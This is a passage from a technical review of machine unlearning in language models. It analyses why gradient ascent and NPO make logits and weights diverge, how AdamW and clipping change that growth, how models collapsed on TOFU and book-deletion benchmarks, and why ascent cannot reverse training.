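*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes the same criticism, that negated cross-entropy lowers the target's probability without guaranteeing that entropy rises. The probability may move to one other token, such as a close synonym. The paper favours pushing predictions towards a uniform distribution, but only among the highest-scoring tokens, because the rest hardly affect the output. Even if ascent did spread probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, as the gradient spread account suggests, the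 result would not match a retrained model, because a model that rated all 50,000 tokens as equally likely would produce gibberish.

The objective depends only on the target's probability, so it doesn't distinguish a plausible wrong answer from a refusal or a string of repeated words. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) says that the desired output is "not well-defined" for any method that only moves the model away from its original output. It reports that the model then tends to produce random tokens, though they are random only in that the objective doesn't specify them.

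Overconfidence can also be a sign of unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that unlearned models often make overconfident predictions, and it uses entropy and the probability of the top token, among other signals, to detect unlearning.

Gu and colleagues show that such confidence can look like an admission of ignorance. They unlearned hazardous biology knowledge from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then gave the models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as option E. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and its variants chose E very often, and with high confidence, since the entropy of their first token had dropped sharply. They chose E at a similarly high rate when its text was replaced with "I like the weather in California". The preference disappeared when the order of the options was shuffled. The NPO model then chose "I don't know" 19 per cent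 of the time and the sentence about the weather 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from choosing at random among five options.

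## How logits and weights grow without limit

An optimiser lowers a target token's logit by changing weights, which also changes the model's output on other text. A single-layer classifier is the simplest model for showing how far the weights move.

### A single layer

Zhang and colleagues use a classifier in which each class has its own weight vector, and a class's logit is the dot product of that vector with the input x. Once the probability p of a forget example's target class is near zero, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the target's weight vector is (1 − p)x, or almost x. Each ascent step at learning rate η therefore subtracts about ηx from the vector and lowers the logit by about η times the squared length of x. With η = 0.01 and a squared length of 10, the logit drops by about 0.1 per step for as long as ascent continues.

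They prove a version of this for logistic regression, which has two classes and one weight vector. The operator computes each step on all n forget examples at once. After t steps, with constants c₁ to c₅ that don't depend on t or n:

```
ascent:  distance from the start lies between c₁ · ηt/√n and c₂ · ηt/√n
NPO:     distance lies between c₃√n · log(1 + c₄ηt/n) and c₃√n · log(1 + c₅ηt/n)
```

The distance in the theorem is the square root of the summed squared changes in the forget examples' logits, so strictly the result is about logits. The ordinary distance between weight vectors also grows linearly under ascent. It grows at least linearly because a given change in the logits requires a weight change at least proportional to it, and at most linearly because no step moves the weights by more than η times the length of the longest input.

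The proof relies on the push, 1 − p, staying between its initial value and 1 for each example, which it does because ascent makes every p fall. Every step then changes every logit by an amount between two positive limits, which can be far apart. If an example starts at p = 0.99, the lower limit contains a factor of 0.01, so the theorem is compatible with the slow start in the two-token example.

In the simplest case, NPO weights an example's gradient in proportion to p, which shrinks exponentially as the logit falls. The total fall, D, therefore grows at a rate of about e^(−D), which gives D = log(1 + t), where t is training time. Going from D = 10 to D = 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as going from 0 to 10.

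The theorem assumes no more forget examples than dimensions, linearly independent inputs, and inputs and starting weights of limited length. It also assumes the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with the dot product of any two below a constant divided by n, so that lowering one example's probability hardly affects the others. Text easily violates these conditions. The output layer of Llama-2-7B takes vectors of 4,096 numbers as input, and the 400 forgotten answers in TOFU's largest task contain more positions than that if they average eleven tokens or more. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length 1, typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in magnitude, but the proof would require every pair among 400 examples to stay below about 1/800.

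Divergence in a single-layer classifier doesn't depend on these conditions. Zhang and colleagues don't give the following argument. The classifier's cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the weights, so its slope never decreases as one moves uphill in a straight line. After a full-batch ascent step, the gradient is therefore at least as long as before. If the first gradient isn't zero, every step raises the loss by at least η times that gradient's squared length. The loss then grows without limit, which is possible only if the weights do too. With near-orthogonality, every forget example's logit also falls, whereas convexity alone shows only that the average loss rises.

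Their synthetic experiment fits this argument. It used 200 forget examples and a model with only 128 trainable weights, which violates the theorem's first condition. They chose learning rates that kept ascent stable for 2,000 steps. By step 1,200, nearly all the methods closely matched the retrained model's predictions on the forget data. On the retain data, ascent kept moving away from the retrained model, even with a retain term added, while NPO with a retain term drifted slowly and then levelled off.

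The theorem doesn't cover retained data. In a single-layer model, ascent changes the weights only along the forget inputs, so a retained input orthogonal to all of them would keep exactly the same logits. The damage to retained data comes from overlap between the retained and forget inputs.

### Several layers

Adding a second layer can turn linear growth into exponential growth. Suppose the competitor's lead over the target in the earlier two-weight network is now a × b, and both weights equal s. With the push near 1, plain ascent raises each weight at a rate equal to the other weight, so s grows exponentially. In five units of time, s becomes 148 times as large and the lead about 22,000 times as large. In a single-layer model with an input of length 1, the lead would increase by only 5.

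*Stable Forgetting* treats multilayer perceptrons in general, starting from the assumption that the loss goes to infinity. Let m be the leading competitor's logit minus the target's, and C the number of classes. The loss then satisfies:

```
m ≤ loss ≤ log(1 + C · e^m)
```

The loss can therefore grow without limit only if m does, which requires at least one logit to go to plus or minus infinity. OPT-2.7B reached an average loss of 163 after ascent. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with that loss must have a gap m between about 152 and 163.

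The logits are the last layer's weight matrix times the last internal vector. If that vector's length is bounded, the logits can diverge only if the weights do. If its length is unbounded, it goes to infinity along some subsequence of steps. The length of the gradient on the last layer's weights is the logit gradient's length times the vector's length, so it also goes to infinity along that subsequence.

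This last part requires that the logit gradient not shrink to zero. *Stable Forgetting* justifies this by claiming that the gradient approaches a vector with +1 for one competitor and −1 for the target, which would require a single competitor to take all the probability. Squeezing makes that likely but doesn't guarantee it, since tied competitors would keep sharing the probability. The proof doesn't need this claim. The target's own entry has size 1 − p, so the gradient's length is at least 1 − p, which approaches 1 however the competitors divide the remaining probability.

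The argument starts by assuming a larger gap because the loss of a multilayer network isn't convex in its weights, so ascent could stall. For example, ascent might switch off all the units in a layer, after which most gradients would be zero.

Transformers also have normalisation layers, which usually rescale the vectors entering each block to a root-mean-square size of about 1 (Choi, Kim and colleagues, *Spectral Unlearning*, 2026). Llama models do the same before the output layer. This limits the size of the internal vector, so it is the weights that diverge. If the operator freezes the output layer and trains only the layers below it, the logits can't diverge. A vector of 4,096 numbers with a root-mean-square size of 1 has length 64, so apart from the normalisation layer's fixed scaling factors, no logit can exceed 64 times the length of its token's weight vector. The loss then has a ceiling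 too, though it may be very high.

A further theorem in *Stable Forgetting* extends the growth to gradients in earlier layers. It assumes that the matrix carrying gradients backwards never loses a direction completely, and that the logit gradient keeps a fixed share of its length along the direction that the output weights amplify most. The proof is incomplete because it also needs two conditions that the paper does not assume. The matrix's smallest amplification must stay above a fixed positive number, not merely above zero at each step, and the layer's input vector must not shrink to zero. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, a single inactive unit in the last hidden layer is enough to violate the condition on the matrix. The theorem therefore makes growth in earlier layers plausible but does not establish it for language models.

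The paper's measurements come from gradient difference, not pure ascent. The experimenters ran 1,000 iterations on TOFU's 10 per cent task with Phi-1.5, training low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices whose product is added to frozen weights. They compared the norms of different parts of the network with their initial values:

| Quantity | Change over 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|
| Feedforward norm, standard LoRA | 280 times the initial value |
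| Feedforward norm, LoRA with an initialisation chosen for the forget data | 245 times the initial value |
| Attention norm | much smaller growth |
| Gradient on attention weights | from 15 to 850 |

Gradients in the feedforward layers reached about 10⁵ and grew more in deeper layers. They stayed between 10 and 100 with adapters that pass the product through a sine function, which limits every entry.

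These figures support the claim that feedforward layers are the weak point, at least in this model. They are less informative about how large the weights became, because a LoRA product normally starts at zero, so an adapter can grow by a large multiple and still be small beside the frozen weights. The 1,000 iterations also go far beyond normal use, since the original TOFU baselines stop after little more than 60 updates. The paper attributes the growth to the ascent term, which is likely given that the retain term was pulling the other way, but it doesn't report how much the norms grow when the same adapters are fine-tuned normally.

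### Three properties that papers run together

Explanations of the instability often conflate an objective with no lower bound, a gradient that doesn't vanish, and weights that diverge. *LUME* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, attributes divergence and nonsensical output directly to the "unbounded" objective. Choi and colleagues likewise say that NPO fixes divergence with a bounded forget term.

A one-dimensional example separates the properties. Again let D be how far the target's logit has fallen, and let plain gradient descent minimise different functions of D, starting from zero and in small steps:

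| Function to minimise | Lowest value | Size of gradient | D at time 100 | D at time 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −D (ascent, once p is small) | none | stays at 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| −log(1 + D) | none | fades | 13.2 | 140 |
| e^(−D) (similar to NPO) | 0, never reached | fades | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| distance between D and 5 | 0, at D = 5 | 1 until D = 5 | 5 | 5 |

The function −log(1 + D) has no lower bound, but its gradient shrinks as D grows, so D grows only like the square root of time. D also goes to infinity under e^(−D), which is bounded below by zero but would reach zero only at infinite D. NPO behaves like this second case, and so does ordinary training when a model can fit its data perfectly, because cross-entropy loss reaches zero only at infinite logits.

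In the last row, the gradient doesn't fade as D approaches the minimum, but D still stops there. The unlearning method UNDIAL also has a persistent gradient that doesn't drive the logits to infinity. It trains the model towards a flattened version of a teacher model's predictions, and Yin and colleagues note that its gradient for a token doesn't vanish as the token's probability approaches zero. At that point, the gradient pushes the probability back up towards the teacher's.

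A loss function with a lower bound can't keep the same downward slope forever, because it can fall only by a finite amount. But for a run of a hundred steps, the important quantity is how fast the logits move, which depends on the gradient and the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues accept that some divergence is "necessary and perhaps unavoidable" in unlearning, but object to its speed under ascent.

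### What the optimiser changes

The theorems above assume plain gradient steps, but practitioners mostly use AdamW. Choi and colleagues show that without its running averages and weight decay, AdamW reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by the learning rate in the direction of its gradient's sign. The exponential growth in the two-weight example then becomes linear in each weight and quadratic in their product. *Stable Forgetting* describes the growth of its feedforward norms as exponential, but its experiments used AdamW, whose limited step size could sustain at most roughly quadratic growth in the adapters' product.

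The same normalisation weakens the theoretical case for NPO. If all the gradients shrank in proportion, sign descent would still take full steps, and NPO's logits would also diverge linearly. But AdamW's running average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps at the usual settings. Over a short run, the average still includes the larger early gradients, so AdamW's steps shrink as NPO's gradients do. This may be why NPO levelled off in Zhang and colleagues' language-model runs, which used AdamW.

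Gradient clipping also reduces exponential growth to linear under plain ascent. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) uses it against "explosive gradients" and notes that it amounts to lowering the learning rate. Clipping does less when combined with AdamW. If it shortens every gradient to the same length, AdamW still takes full steps, as it would with any steady gradient.

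The ascent gradient can instead be capped relative to the gradient on retained data. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for image-generating diffusion models, rescaling the ascent gradient to about 10 per cent of the retain gradient's length. It proves that the retain loss then falls at each sufficiently small step, but notes that the theory doesn't guarantee any forgetting. The ascent gradient now shrinks whenever the retain gradient does, which changes the property that causes the instability, namely that the ascent gradient doesn't shrink on its own.

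In some settings, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, stops the weights from growing without limit. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if full-batch AdamW converges with learning rates that sum to infinity, no weight ends up larger than 1 divided by the decay factor. Zhang and colleagues used a factor of 0.01, which gives a limit of 100, far above the usual size of a language model's weights. Their model collapsed despite the weight decay, which at their learning rate of at most 10⁻⁵ shrank each weight by at most one part in ten million per step, or about a thousandth of one per cent over 125 updates.

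*Stable Forgetting* leaves open whether an explicit penalty on the weights would help. The two-weight example suggests that a mild penalty would not. With a standard squared penalty, the objective falls by s² as the weights grow while the penalty rises by only 0.01 × s², so the total still has no lowest value. *Stable Forgetting* also tests clipping the weights to between −1.5 and 1.5, which makes divergence impossible but performed worse than the smooth limits. The paper attributes this to abrupt changes in the gradient at the boundaries.

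Learning-rate decay limits how far the weights can move in total. If each step moves them by at most a fixed multiple of the learning rate, the whole run can't move them further than that multiple of the summed learning rates. A rate proportional to 1/t would make ascent's distance grow logarithmically, as NPO's does with a constant rate. But the schedule would slow unlearning for all tokens at once, including those the model had not yet forgotten.

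There is little direct evidence on how the optimiser affects divergence. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) compares Adam with simpler optimisers, and *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) finds that normalising the gradients makes a large difference, but both measure how well forgetting survives later retraining. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) reports that, for a method that balances the forget and retain losses, one pass with AdamW moved both losses further than five passes with plain gradient steps. Choi and colleagues ran gradient difference on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and replaced AdamW with SOAP, an optimiser that takes account of the structure of each weight matrix. Their combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility rose from 0.38 to 0.61, against 0.74 for the retrained model, but as forgetting increased, utility fell from 0.63 to 0.48.

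Ascent can ruin a model long before its weights become large. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on TOFU's 10 per cent task, the learning rate rose during the first of ten passes and then fell linearly. The rates over roughly 125 updates add up to about 0.0006, so AdamW can't have moved a typical weight much further than that. But each output of a layer in Llama-2-7B is a sum of thousands of products of weights and inputs. For a single input, sign descent changes all the weights in directions that shift this sum the same way. With 4,096 inputs of typical size 1, changing each weight by 0.0006 can shift the sum by about 2, and the shifted output then passes through the remaining layers.

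## Collapse measured in language models

An ascent step on a few forget-set answers changes weights that the model uses for all text. The step raises the loss on other text more when that text's gradient aligns more closely with the gradient of the forgotten text. Measurements on TOFU show that the two align closely enough for ascent to ruin a model within tens of steps.

### How the damage reaches other text

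Let g_f be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient of the loss on some other text, such as the retain set. An ascent step moves the weights by η · g_f. If the step is small, it changes the two losses by these amounts:

```
change in loss on the forget set ≈ η · (g_f · g_f)
change in loss on other text     ≈ η · (g_r · g_f)
```

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step harms the other text if the sum is positive and helps it if the sum is negative. Ascent doesn't compute g_r, so it can't avoid harmful directions.

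For the output layer, the dot product between two positions in two texts has a simple form, which follows from the logit gradient given earlier. Let h be the model's last internal vector at a position. Let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits there, which is the list of token probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target token's entry. With a prime marking the second position:

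```
dot product of the two gradients = (e · e′) × (h · h′)
```

Take the sentence in which Carmen Montenegro "writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and suppose that the retain set has a similar sentence about another author. When the next word is "of", the contexts are alike, so h · h′ is large and positive. The target token is also the same, which gives:

```
e · e′ = (1 − p)(1 − p′) + [sum of p(v) · p′(v) over competitors v]
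```

Neither term can be negative, so ascent on Montenegro's sentence also makes "of" less probable in the other author's sentence. If the two targets differ, e · e′ can be negative, because the retained target is one of the competitor tokens whose logits ascent raises at the forget-set position. The retained text may then even become more probable. The damage should therefore fall mainly on what the texts share, such as grammar and stock phrases.

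Yin and colleagues found that about 44 per cent of the distinct two-word sequences in the questions and answers of TOFU's 10 per cent forget set also occur in its retain set.

The formula also predicts that the damage speeds up, because each step that makes retained text less probable makes the next step more harmful to it. If the model gives both targets a probability of 0.99, the term (1 − p)(1 − p′) is 0.0001. Once both probabilities have fallen to 0.01, the term is 0.98, almost 10,000 times as large.

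Text that the model predicts with less confidence is vulnerable from the start. With p = 0.99 for a memorised target and p′ = 0.5 for the same token elsewhere, the term is 0.005, fifty times its value for the memorised token paired with itself. The first ascent steps could raise the loss more at that other position than at the memorised one, unless the two internal vectors are dissimilar. Across unrelated text, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the formula doesn't determine the total damage.

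### The G-effect during one run

The G-effect figures in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* measure this alignment in a real model. Ascent's objective has the gradient −g_f, so the G-effects on the two datasets are:

```
G-effect on the forget set = −(g_f · g_f)
G-effect on the retain set = −(g_r · g_f)
```

Because of the minus sign, a negative G-effect means the step raises the loss on the dataset being measured. A good unlearning step would have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a zero or positive G-effect on the retain set. The paper argues that such steps should exist because the gradients of the two datasets normally differ at least slightly.

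In the paper's Llama-2-7B run, plain ascent's G-effect on the forget set fell to about −3.5 × 10⁵. Its G-effect on the retain set was also negative, reaching a similar size at about the same time. If the two values are equal, a small plain gradient step raises the loss on the retained authors as much as on the forgotten ones.

Equal values also mean that g_r is at least as long as g_f, because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. Fine-tuning on all the authors should have left the model with a short g_r, so the retain gradient must have grown a great deal during the run. We would expect this growth from the product formula, in which the gradient on retained text grows as that text becomes less probable.

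At the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ that Maini and colleagues used for TOFU, a G-effect of −3.5 × 10⁵ corresponds to a rise of 3.5 in the loss from one plain gradient step. The dot product doesn't accurately predict changes that large, but the figure gives a rough sense of how sharply the model was changing in the middle of the run.

The damage accumulates from step to step, so the smaller values late in the run show only that further harm had slowed.

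Two things limit how far these figures generalise. First, the dot product describes a plain gradient step, whereas AdamW rescales each weight's gradient and so moves in a different direction. Second, TOFU's retained authors resemble the forgotten ones far more than ordinary text does, so the G-effect on unrelated text might be smaller. The paper also reports that even plain ascent can remove more than it damages when the experimenter tightly controls the amount of unlearning, which is consistent with a run in which the worst harm came after step 20.

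### Which layers suffer most

The G-effect is a dot product over all the weights, so the paper could also split it into a sum of contributions from each layer. The first eleven layers contributed far more than the middle or deep layers, although the three groups are about the same size. The input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, contributed almost nothing.

The paper concludes that ascent distorts general knowledge stored in the early layers and does less harm to context-specific knowledge in the later layers. The gradient measurement doesn't establish this, because the later layers' weights can amplify a gradient as it propagates back to an early layer. A large gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to a layer's weights, without showing what the layer stores.

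In *Stable Forgetting*, by contrast, feedforward gradients grew more in deeper layers. Which layers fail first may depend on the model, the retain term, and whether the experimenter trains adapters or the full weights.

The paper suggests that the output layer's G-effect stayed large because the layer keeps scaling its outputs, which lowers an objective that has no minimum. The product formula is exact for the output layer and shows why the harm to retained text can persist there. When a forgotten and a retained position have the same target and both probabilities are near zero, e · e′ is at least about 1. The dot product of the two gradients then becomes small only if the internal vectors shrink or stop pointing in similar directions.

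### Forget quality and utility on TOFU

The G-effect gives the direction of the damage at each step. Zhang and colleagues measured the outcome with TOFU's own scores. They ran plain gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over the forget set, using AdamW, batches of 32 and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

On the task that removes 1 per cent of the data, or 40 question-answer pairs, the model was scored after every gradient step. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. Training made ten passes over the 40 pairs, which takes between 10 and 20 steps depending on how the training program handles the incomplete batch, so the model was getting worse for at least four steps and possibly as many as fourteen. Adding a retain loss did not move the peak.

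When the model had to forget 5 or 10 per cent of the data, forget quality again rose and then dropped to a tiny fraction of its peak, but even the peak was below 0.05. The initial rise fits the idea that ascent first moves the model towards the retrained one. Forget quality then fell because it also drops when the model overshoots the retrained one.

Model utility fell quickly to zero. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so the collapse of just one could have caused this. But two other results on the 5 per cent task indicate that the damage spread well beyond invented authors who resemble the forgotten ones. The model ended up writing gibberish, and its predictions on questions about the real world moved rapidly away from those of the original model. Zhang and colleagues measured this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions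 are identical and grows as they differ.

Zhang and colleagues scored the models on the larger tasks only once per pass, about every six steps on the 5 per cent task and every twelve on the 10 per cent task. On the 1 per cent task the whole rise took six steps, so the models on the larger tasks could have briefly reached 0.05 between two measurements, even though none of their recorded scores did.

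The test is also stricter when there are more questions. By the standard formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the p-value drops below 0.05 when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds these values:

| Questions per model | Largest gap that still passes |
|---|---|
| 40 (the 1 per cent task) | about 0.30 |
| 200 (the 5 per cent task) | about 0.14 |
| 300 (the most that Zhang and colleagues sampled) | about 0.11 |

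A model with a gap of 0.2 between its truth ratios and the retrained model's would pass on the smallest task and fail on the other two. Part of the apparent difficulty of forgetting more authors therefore comes from the scoring. Scoring alone doesn't explain gradient ascent's failure on the 5 per cent task, because NPO passed the same test there. It also doesn't explain the later collapse, in which forget quality fell by many orders of magnitude.

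Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone using ascent has to stop early, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop. In the two-token example, the window for stopping is short and shifts with the starting probability, which may explain why. Any score reported for ascent therefore depends heavily on the choice of checkpoint.

### Runs on later models

Llama-2-7B dates from July 2023. In later experiments, plain ascent also caused models from 2024 to collapse, although the collapse took different forms.

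Yin and colleagues tested gradient ascent in 2026 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 10 per cent of TOFU as the data to forget. The resulting model had a utility of 0.000 and produced only noise. Its answers about the forgotten authors had no overlap with the originals. They excluded gradient ascent from their comparison of fourteen methods as a "degenerate boundary case".

They also measured how far ascent had overshot. For each answer, they took the position where the model was least certain and compared the probability of the target token with that of its strongest competitor. In the retrained model, which had never been trained on these authors, the competitor was typically about 55 times as probable as the target. After ascent, it was about 10³² times as probable, far past the point of matching the retrained model.

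Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned the ruined model on 20 of the forgotten examples to see whether it would recover the others. Its ROUGE-L score, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, was 0.040 on the remaining forgotten answers, against an average of 0.41 for the fourteen other methods. This low score is not evidence of secure, selective forgetting, because a model that can no longer write sentences scores low on any text.

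The test covered only one of the five starting checkpoints that Yin and colleagues used in that comparison, and another unlearning method had already altered that checkpoint. In their run with one example per step, the retain loss rose into the hundreds after about ten examples, less than a third of a single batch in Zhang and colleagues' runs. This shows that using a more recent model doesn't reliably prevent collapse, but it doesn't show that the newer model is more fragile, because the starting points and optimiser settings also differ.

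### Repeated deletion requests

An operator who removes data on request will have to unlearn more than once, and each run after the first starts from a model that earlier runs have changed. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for one pass on ten books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and then unlearned one book at a time, starting with *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. They ran all ten requests on Llama and six on Mistral.

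For each request, they split the book into 200-token chunks, using the first half of each chunk as the prompt and the second half as the answer to forget. They trained LoRA adapters for one pass over the book, in batches of two. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for the first five requests with Llama and the first three with Mistral, and 10⁻⁶ after that.

They tracked three scores that bear on collateral damage. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with four options per question, so guessing gives 0.25. In MT-Bench, another language model rates the quality of open-ended answers on a scale from 1 to 10. They also measured the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between the model's continuations of passages from a hundred other books and the real text. These are the results for plain gradient ascent:

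| Requests completed | Llama: MMLU | Llama: MT-Bench | Llama: overlap, other books | Mistral: MMLU | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: overlap, other books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 8.2 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 6.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 7.8 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 8.0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
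| 5 | 0.31 | 7.6 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.23 | not run | not run | not run |

Llama's exam score fell from 0.66 to 0.58 after unlearning one book, to 0.31 after five, and to 0.20 after ten. Guessing would score about 0.25, so besides losing knowledge, the model may have stopped giving answers in the form the exam requires. Its conversation suffered much less, and its MT-Bench score never fell below 7.4.

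Despite this damage, Llama forgot little. Its continuations of the Sherlock Holmes stories had an overlap of 0.27 with the real text before unlearning and 0.25 after the first request. The starting value was already close to the 0.23 for other books, which suggests that one pass of fine-tuning had not made the model memorise the stories word for word. In that case, most target tokens had probabilities well below 1, and the gradients would have been large from the first step, whereas they start small on memorised text.

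With every unlearning method that Dou and colleagues tested, the model's overlap with a book removed earlier sometimes rose again after later unlearning requests.

Llama 3.1 withstood many more updates than Llama-2-7B-chat did on TOFU. A single request to unlearn a 100,000-word book takes at least 250 updates (500 chunks in batches of two), whereas ten passes over TOFU's 5 per cent forget set take fewer than 75. This isn't good evidence that Llama 3.1 is more stable, because a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ usually changes a model much less when training LoRA adapters, which start from zero, than when updating the model's weights directly.

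Mistral failed in the opposite way. Its learning rate, batch size and number of passes were the same as Llama's for the first three requests, so these settings don't explain the difference. On other books, Mistral's overlap with the real text halved after the first request and fell almost to zero after the second. At the fourth request, every score became exactly zero, even though the learning rate had just been cut to a tenth of its earlier value. Since MT-Bench ratings start at 1, a zero probably means that the model produced nothing to rate, as it would if its weights had overflowed into invalid numbers.

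Mistral's MMLU score did not reveal the collapse. After the third unlearning request, it was still 0.61, the same as before any unlearning. Answering a multiple-choice question takes a single token, and a model can still rank four letters correctly when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

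## Why ascent does not undo training

Gradient ascent on the forget set does not reverse ordinary training, which mixes the forget set with other data, although it is usually justified as doing so. If it did, the collapses described above would only mean that the experimenters ran ascent for too long, and a shorter run would bring the model close to the retrained one. The reversal is exact in the two-token example, but there the model trained only on the target token.

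### Gradients at the wrong weights

Each training step follows the gradient at the model's weights at that moment, whereas ascent starts from the final weights. Suppose one training step on a forget example took the weights from θ₀ to θ₁. An ascent step from θ₁ returns to θ₀ only if the gradient is the same at both points, and for memorised text it usually isn't. If the target token had a probability of 0.05 when training reached it and has 0.99 at the end, the gradient with respect to its logit has shrunk in magnitude from 0.95 to 0.01. One ascent step then reverses about 1 per cent of what the training step added.

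Thudi and colleagues give the idea of reversal a precise form by expanding a run of plain gradient steps around its starting point. Write g₀ and g₁ for the gradients on the first two batches, and H₁ for the Hessian on the second batch, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights move. Two steps of training then give:

```
θ₂ = θ₀ − η · g₀(θ₀) − η · g₁(θ₁)

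g₁(θ₁) ≈ g₁(θ₀) − η · H₁ · g₀(θ₀)

θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − η · [g₀(θ₀) + g₁(θ₀)] + η² · H₁ · g₀(θ₀)
```

Repeating the substitution for t steps gives:

```
θ_t ≈ θ₀ − η · [sum of every batch's gradient at θ₀] + curvature terms
```

Inside the brackets, each batch contributes separately and the order of the batches doesn't matter. To remove a forget example's contribution, an operator could multiply its gradient by the learning rate and the number of passes, divide by the batch size, and add the result back to the weights. Thudi and colleagues call this single gradient unlearning. It resembles an ascent step, except that it uses the gradient at θ₀, the weights before training. On TOFU, θ₀ would be the weights of the base model, which had not yet seen any of the invented authors.

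The curvature terms are the part that this correction leaves in place. Each one multiplies an earlier batch's gradient by a later batch's Hessian, because the forget example changed the weights at which the model computed every later gradient. Even the largest of these terms include t − 1 that involve a given batch, and each costs at least as much as a gradient. With one example per batch, removing them would cost as much as training again. Their total length has an approximate upper limit, in which σ is the largest curvature on any batch:

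```
length of curvature terms ≤ η · σ · (t − 1)/2 · (distance from θ₀ to θ_t)
```

Thudi and colleagues write η² where this formula has η because they omit a factor of 1/η when they replace the summed gradients with the distance the weights moved. This error doesn't affect how the limit depends on the other quantities. The limit is zero if training lasted a single step or if the loss has no curvature, so that gradients are the same everywhere. Ascent from the final weights can also retrace training on a curved loss, as in the two-token example, but only if the steps are very small and training used only the forget set.

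An invented one-weight model shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let the loss be w²/2 on a retained example and (w − 10)²/2 on a forget example, with a learning rate of 0.1. Training starts at w = 0. One step on the forget example moves w to 1, and ten steps on the retained example then shrink it to 0.35. A model retrained without the forget example would have stayed at 0.

Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the logged update of 1, which gives −0.65, and a single ascent step gives −0.62. Both results are farther from 0 than the model was before unlearning, because training on the retained example had already removed about two thirds of the forget example's influence. Subtracting updates doesn't reverse training when later steps depended on earlier ones, even if the updates were recorded perfectly.

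The experiments in *Unrolling SGD* used a gradient at the final weights, so they tested something close to ordinary ascent. Thudi and colleagues trained one network on a sequence of batches and a second on the same sequence without its first batch. They then applied one ascent step on the omitted batch to the first network and measured how far its weights were from the second network's. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, this distance grew with the length of training. It also correlated with the error their formula predicted, at 0.93 when training started from scratch and 0.97 when it started from a network already trained for 80 passes.

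They also added a penalty to the training loss that kept the weights closer to their starting point. For DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to classify film reviews, the penalty cut the distance to the retrained weights from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at 92 per cent. Ascent therefore ends nearer to the retrained weights when training was short or moved the weights little. The single ascent step probably contributes little to these distances, because a step from a trained network is short. Most of the distance must come from the two training runs drifting apart after they differ by one batch.

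The theory and experiments both use a constant learning rate and no momentum. AdamW makes reversal even harder because each step depends on running averages of earlier gradients.

### Models that fit all their data

Large networks often have enough weights to fit every training example, in which case many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that the original model then already minimises the loss on the retain set. So does the retrained model, which means that the retain loss can't tell them apart. They define the target of unlearning with a second criterion:

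```
target = the θ with the smallest R(θ), among all θ that minimise the loss on the retain set
```

R measures complexity, for instance by the length of the weight vector. This is a reasonable stand-in for retraining in simple models such as linear regression with more weights than examples, where gradient descent starting from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

A linear model with two weights, a and b, predicts a times the first input plus b times the second. The retained example has inputs (1, 0) and answer 1, and the forget example has inputs (1, 1) and answer 3. Training on both gives the weights (1, 2), while training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0). Since b is 2 only because of the forget example, keeping the original weights would leak information about it. But the original model fits both examples exactly, so with a squared-error loss both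 gradients are zero, and an ascent step leaves the weights at (1, 2).

Block and colleagues prove that when a model fits its training data exactly, a single update using any combination of the forget gradient, the retain gradient and random noise changes the weights only by the noise, because both gradients are zero.

The theorem applies less directly to language models because the gradient on a memorised token is small but not zero, and AdamW enlarges small gradients. Ascent does change language models, and after the first step the model no longer fits the data exactly.

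Plain ascent can't reliably reach the retrained model, however many steps it takes, because it doesn't use the retained data. Suppose the retained example in the two-weight model had been (0, 1) with answer 2. Training on both examples would again give the weights (1, 2), and the forget example would be the same, but retraining would give (0, 2) instead of (1, 0). Plain ascent uses only the final weights and the forget set, so it would make the same updates in both cases. After any number of steps, its weights could therefore match at most one of the two retrained models.

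Block and colleagues' own method uses that information to shrink the weights only in directions that leave the model's predictions on retained examples unchanged, at least for small changes to the weights. In the two-weight example, this removes only the 2.

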